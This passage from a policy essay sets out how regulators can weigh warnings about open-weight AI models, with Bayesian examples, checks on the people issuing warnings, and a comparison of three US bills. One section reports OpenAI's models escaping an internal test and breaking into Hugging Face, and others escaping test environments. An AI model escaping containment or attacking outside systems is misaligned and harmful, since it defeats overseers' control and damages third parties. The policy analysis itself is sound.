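| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, all subjects | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it had since narrowed. Epoch AI's October estimate is longer than AISI's, but the two groups used different tests and methods, so the difference doesn't show that the gap widened again. Epoch AI found a shorter gap across all subjects than in cybersecurity, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

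All the estimates put open models behind the best closed ones, but by less than a year. The short lag weakens the case that keeping a model closed will contain its abilities for long, though the existence of any lag undercuts claims that open models are already as dangerous as the best closed ones. The estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, so they leave out stronger models that laboratories have not released.

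### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, which complicates simple warnings about open weights. The models were closed and run by their own developer. Nobody had stolen them or stripped their safeguards, and the failure was in OpenAI's containment. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and independent researchers also disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments that summer.

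A closed model did have one advantage, because its developer could shut it down. If the intruder at Hugging Face had been running on downloaded weights, perhaps nobody could have done so. But that advantage depends on the developer noticing what its model is doing.

The defence relied on GLM-5.2, which is equally awkward for the closed laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face, attacked by one American company's models, got more help from a Chinese model than from another American company's. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because its safeguards were weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks. A model that never refuses will help criminals write attack code as well as help investigators read it.

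Registration schemes for trusted defenders could partly solve this problem for closed models if companies sign up before they need help. Hugging Face could start using GLM-5.2 at once, and it kept the evidence on its own machines. One incident can't show how often open models help defenders or attackers, but it refutes the idea that buying only closed Western models is always safer, which is roughly what Sarah Friar had told companies in Dublin.

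### Which warnings held up

| Warning | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Mythos could carry out serious attacks by itself | Held up, at least against weakly defended systems |
| Other developers would soon match Mythos Preview | Held up within five months |
| Open models with these abilities would cause a wave of serious attacks | Untested, with no publicly attributed case by early October |
| GPT-2 would flood the internet with convincing fakes | Did not happen with GPT-2 |
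| DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and hijack | Held up for the 2025 models, less clearly for newer Chinese ones |
| DeepSeek's models cost more than American equivalents | True of the 2025 comparison, mostly reversed by May 2026 |
| Chinese open-weight models contain backdoors | Untested, and no tester has published one |
| Closed models are safer for companies to rely on | Not shown, and the Hugging Face incident counts against it |

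The warnings that held up came with named models and tasks that others could repeat. But no laboratory or agency has said which model the backdoor warning refers to or what result would count as finding no backdoor, so even a year of clean tests would not refute it.

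## How a policymaker can assess a warning

A policymaker who hears that a model may contain a backdoor can't run a conclusive test for one, and often has to decide before better evidence exists. They can still work out how much the warning alone should change their opinion, then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the source of the warning.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new open-weight model is dangerous, and a laboratory that keeps its own models closed then warns about it. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on how likely the laboratory would have been to say the same about a safe model.

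If 20 of 100 strong rival models are dangerous, a careful laboratory that warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones will issue 16 correct warnings and 8 false ones. A model it warns about then has a 67% chance of being dangerous (16 in 24). A second laboratory that warns about 95% of the dangerous models and 70% of the safe ones will issue 19 correct warnings and 56 false ones. Its warning raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 25% (19 in 75).

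The second laboratory misses fewer dangerous models, but its warnings give the regulator almost no information. The regulator learns more when the laboratory doesn't warn, because only one of the 25 models it doesn't warn about is dangerous, so the chance of danger falls to 4%.

Nobody knows these rates for a real laboratory, because testing or later events have shown so few warnings to be right or wrong. Agreement from a second closed laboratory adds little if it has the same commercial reasons to warn. Two warnings of the less careful kind would raise the chance that the warning is correct from 25% to only about 32% if the second laboratory reached its view separately, and would leave it at 25% if the second was repeating the first laboratory's claim.

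A test by someone with no product to sell is far more informative than an incumbent's warning. Suppose the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the regulator initially thinks there is a 25% chance that a model is dangerous, a bad result would raise that estimate to about 75%, and a clean one would lower it to about 4%.

### Six checks

A regulator who can't get such a test quickly can ask six questions about the warning, though a clever person can answer any one of them convincingly even when the warning is unjustified.

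*Is the claim specific enough to be proved wrong?* Someone who names a model, a version and a way it could cause harm risks embarrassment if the claim turns out to be false. But a specific claim can still be impossible to check, like Microsoft's claim of 235 patent infringements, or trivial, like a report of a jailbreak that works equally well on every other model.

*Can outsiders test it?* The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI results entirely on "institutional faith", and the same standard should apply to claims about a rival's AI. A warner can evade this check by inviting tests of only the things its rival does badly.

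*Does the proposed rule bind the warner too?* If it does, the warner also bears the burden of an exaggerated warning. A warner can get around this test by proposing a rule that applies to everyone but burdens rivals more, or one that hardly binds anybody. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have applied to Anthropic, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. When someone offers a reassurance rather than a warning, the regulator should ask whether the speaker would suffer if the danger turned out to be real.

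A policymaker can check whether the proposed remedy fits the danger. A company that says a rival copied its product can take the complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that using national security powers to handle such complaints abuses those powers. Someone issuing a warning can pass this check by publicly asking for a modest remedy and leaving officials to go further.

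*Did the warner give up anything by issuing the warning?* A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if a dishonest warner would refuse to make it. Publicity from the warning can be worth more to the warner than what it gave up.

A policymaker can check whether parties with opposing interests confirm the warning. This is the hardest check to fake, but a company can fund a group that looks independent, as the American railways did. Two companies may also be opponents on one question and allies on another.

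Specific claims, outside tests and the views of opposed parties mainly help a policymaker judge whether a warning is accurate. Looking at whom the proposed rule would bind and what the warner gave up to issue the warning mainly helps in judging whether the warner is sincere. It also matters whether the remedy fits the problem, because even an accurate and sincere warning can lead to a useless rule.

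### Four cases

The table applies the checks to a Federal Reserve advisory about backdoors, which was Dean Ball's example of regulatory risk, and to three public positions from 2026.

| | Advisory on backdoors | Amodei's three requests | Mythos warning | Industry letter's reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to be wrong | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can test it | They could find a backdoor but not rule one out | Partly | Yes, and AISI did | Not as worded |
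| Binds the speaker | No | The safety tests would | Yes | Signers would bear little of the harm |
| Remedy fits the danger | Poorly | Mostly | Yes, for a few months | Yes for copying, not for misuse |
| Cost to the speaker | Almost nothing | Some | Lost sales, offset by publicity | Almost nothing |
| Opponents confirm it | No | On testing, partly | On the model's abilities | On competition, not on security |

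The advisory would be a poor security measure whether Ball was recommending it or only predicting it. A real backdoor would threaten a start-up as much as a bank, but the advisory would frighten off only the bank, and it would not help either one check the model's code or limit what the model can access. Ball also objected to open-weight models on economic grounds. cloudmagazin (2026) quotes him as writing on 17 July that they "deter further AI capex" (investment in computing) because a free competitor soon matches each expensive new model. OpenAI has an obvious stake in that argument, and a security advisory would give it the same commercial benefit without anyone having to defend the economics. According to Just Security, officials did float warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators that summer.

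Amodei's requests are three separate cases, and mandatory testing is the strongest, because it would bind Anthropic and because he left the result open. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), thinks exempting smaller developers is the right answer to the charge of self-interest, but that AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. It notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of tests more easily than a small open-source team. In Anthropic's published statement, Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree.

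His case for chip limits includes the claim that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that claim could turn out to be wrong. But the limits would burden Anthropic's Chinese rivals and not Anthropic. Mishcon de Reya objects that the argument is about which government has powerful AI, so it may be sound American policy without being a safety argument. A safety test couldn't show whether the argument is right.

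The crackdown on distillation is the weakest of the three requests. Outsiders can't see the account records that would prove copying, and a crackdown would fall on competitors. Just Security fears that officials would use unproven accusations to ban Chinese models while approving open models from elsewhere. The venture capital firm Foundation Capital goes further in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, saying the three requests together "amount to something close" to a ban. That seems too strong for the testing request, since an open model could pass the tests, but it is a fair worry about the distillation crackdown. Anthropic could reduce that worry by showing its account records to a neutral body such as the trade commission.

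The Mythos warning passes the most checks, and it affected policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement of the model's hacking abilities moved her to support a federal AI bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Legislators had good reason to take the warning seriously because AISI tested the model the same month. The announcement should have counted for much less if AISI had found nothing.

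The industry letter shows why reassurances need the same scrutiny as warnings. The Atlantic Council quotes its claim that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Because of the word "may", no result could contradict that claim. The letter's economic claims are better supported. Amodei, who rejected its security argument, agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses, even though his company would lose from all three. A separate letter of 22 July, from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies, cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. That figure can be checked, though Y Combinator surveyed its own network. A policymaker could therefore rely on the letters as evidence of how a ban would hurt start-ups,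 but not of how safe the models are.

### Rules that leave less doubt

These checks take time, and a bank deciding which model to buy can't repeat them for every rumour. Governments can do some of the work for buyers by changing the rules for publishing warnings.

Policymakers could set thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of whether its weights are open. Mishcon de Reya thinks such a rule is easier to justify in law than one based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm. It also removes the incumbent's easiest argument, that a rival is dangerous because of how it distributes its product. Capability is hard to measure, though, so lawmakers tend to use the computing power spent on training as a stand-in. That measure can miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power, including one built by distillation.

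A policymaker can also have models tested by the same standards regardless of their country of origin. A proposal in Just Security would let any model, including Chinese ones, onto the American market once it passed tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Beijing would have little basis to object in principle, because China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit models for approval before offering them to the public. However, a criminal could still download a model that had failed the tests.

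Who pays the tester also matters. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Even then, an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Government testers don't have that problem, but they work for officials who may want a particular result.

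A government that issues an advisory should publish its grounds, meaning the model and version, the flaw, the test and what the model was compared with. If the evidence is secret, cleared testers from an allied country could at least confirm that it exists. The White House did not set a good example with its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which it finished in August 2026 and had still not published in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what standard a model had met.

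Advisories and orders should expire unless officials renew them with new evidence. Otherwise a doubt can last for years, as the Pentagon's uncertainty over open source did. By then, the model that raised the doubt may have changed several times.

The most direct way to reduce regulatory risk is a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions from penalties. For example, a bank might qualify if it runs a tested model on its own machines, blocks the model's access to the internet and reviews any code it writes. A promise of time to adjust would also help. The bank in the earlier calculation stood to save $3 million by switching models and to lose $30 million in a ban. If the government guaranteed two years to replace any banned model, the loss might fall to $12 million, because the bank could make the change during routine upgrades. The chance of a ban at which the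 bank breaks even would then rise from 10% to 25%, so the 12% chance would no longer deter it from adopting the model.

If someone found a working backdoor, that guarantee would entitle the bank to keep using a compromised model. A safe harbour should protect users from penalties for past use but leave officials free to stop a proven danger quickly.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals before the US Congress would put parts of this into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

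| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Model must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
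| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill, one party | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, two parties |

FRONTIER has the longest history. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original version, which went to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not joined the new bill. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of MONITOR. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican behind SAFE AI. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

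The July text of FRONTIER dealt most directly with vague warnings. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, open or closed. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk that it would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The secretary had to state the basis for each order and what would end it, and had to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

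Under those terms, the Commerce Department would have had to give reasons for its June order against Anthropic, and usually give the company a chance to fix the problem first. The time limits wouldn't have helped, because the order lasted only 18 days.

The text also built marginal risk into its definition of danger by counting help with a weapon only if it was "not otherwise publicly available". This stops a warner from counting abilities that anyone can already download. But because the definition compares each model with whatever is already public, it would allow a gradual build-up of danger that a fixed baseline would catch.

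Its heaviest duties fell on the largest companies. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years needed continuous outside assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts that group at roughly five companies. A law like this doesn't look like an incumbent's attempt to burden small rivals. Its weakness is that a start-up could publish a powerful open-weight model without that assessment, and the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them to cover it.

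FRONTIER would also do little about the method Ball described. The July text made its emergency orders the only way for a federal agency to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. A Federal Reserve advisory doesn't formally restrict anything, so the Fed could still issue one without evidence.

MONITOR would remove buyers' doubt about whether a model was lawful by approving or rejecting it. Open-weight developers could also cite an official finding, as drug makers can. But if the regulator favored established companies, slow approvals could hold back their competitors as a scare would.

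SAFE AI would go furthest. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process along with emergency powers, though the protection this gives will depend on the final text. Using government evaluators would avoid having laboratories pay their own testers. But CAISI would set the limits on model improvement, and foreign developers already have reason to doubt its neutrality.

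All such schemes have a timing problem. Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal for federal rules, notes that most of the testing methods and certified assessors such laws rely on don't exist yet. It warns against cancelling state laws before the federal substitute works.

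### When waiting for proof is dangerous

The most serious objection to these checks is that they take time, and published weights can't be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a damaging mistake.

A regulator can act without proof, which may come too late. How much evidence they need depends on the cost of wrongly releasing a model and the cost of wrongly withholding it. Suppose releasing a model would cause $20 billion of damage if it is dangerous. Withholding it would cost its would-be users $1 billion whether or not it is dangerous, and would prevent only half of the damage, because another developer will soon release something similar. A three-month pause would cost $0.1 billion and allow the test described earlier, after which the regulator would release the model if the result is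 clean and withhold it if not.

| Expected cost | After the careful laboratory's warning (67% chance of danger) | After the frequent warner's (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $13.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Withhold | $7.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Pause and test | $8.1 billion | $3.2 billion |

Releasing the model is the worst choice in both columns, so even a weak warning can justify a delay. Testing is worth the wait if the warning comes from the frequent warner. A more credible warner can get faster action. If the careful laboratory gives the warning, the regulator should withhold the model at once, because even after a clean test the chance of danger would be 18%, which is too high to risk release.

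The numbers are invented, but they also show why the choice of remedy matters. Suppose the weights are already public and the government bans American businesses from using them, again at a cost of $1 billion. Criminals will ignore the ban, so it might prevent 2% of the damage, or $0.4 billion. The ban would then cost more than it saves, even if the model is certainly dangerous. This is Amodei's argument against such bans. It holds for misuse but not for a backdoor, where the businesses themselves would be the victims and a ban could prevent most of the harm.

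The objection is harder to answer when a disaster would cost far more than $20 billion. If a model might contribute to a pandemic that costs $2 trillion, withholding it is worth a cost of $1 billion when the chance of danger is above 0.1%. The regulator's own initial doubt is then enough to justify withholding the model, so it hardly matters who gives the warning or why.

Some people accept that conclusion, but it has two awkward consequences for an incumbent who relies on it. It applies equally to closed models, which can escape their developers' control, as OpenAI's did in July. It also makes the estimate of the damage more important than the estimate of the chance, so policymakers need to check the damage estimate most carefully. Someone who warns of a pandemic should be able to say what the model can do for a would-be attacker that a textbook or an existing model can't. Testers can examine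 this before release, without waiting for an attack.

A policymaker can sensibly require more evidence for longer or more severe restrictions. FRONTIER's July text worked roughly this way, allowing a short order on a preliminary finding and a longer one only after a full finding. Such an order may not stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing its model's weights, which cannot be undone. Some of the best precautions for that case, such as fixing a hospital's software, are worthwhile whether or not the warning is true. Mishcon de Reya recommends designing systems on the assumption that attackers already have capable AI, as cryptographers assume that attackers know the algorithm.

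False alarms do harm beyond depriving people of a product. Lawfare argues that the June order damaged the trust of AI users around the world in a way that will be difficult to repair, even though the government reversed it. Competitors quickly tried to profit. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate. If the aim was to keep powerful AI under American control, the order may have worked against it.

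False alarms also make later warnings less useful. If laboratories learn that a false warning about a rival has no consequences for them, a careful one may go from warning about 10% of safe models to warning about 70%. A regulator would then give its next warning about as much weight as the frequent warner's, even if it was true. In the example above, a regulator who would once have withheld a dangerous model immediately would first spend three months testing it, and the test would miss the danger one time in ten.
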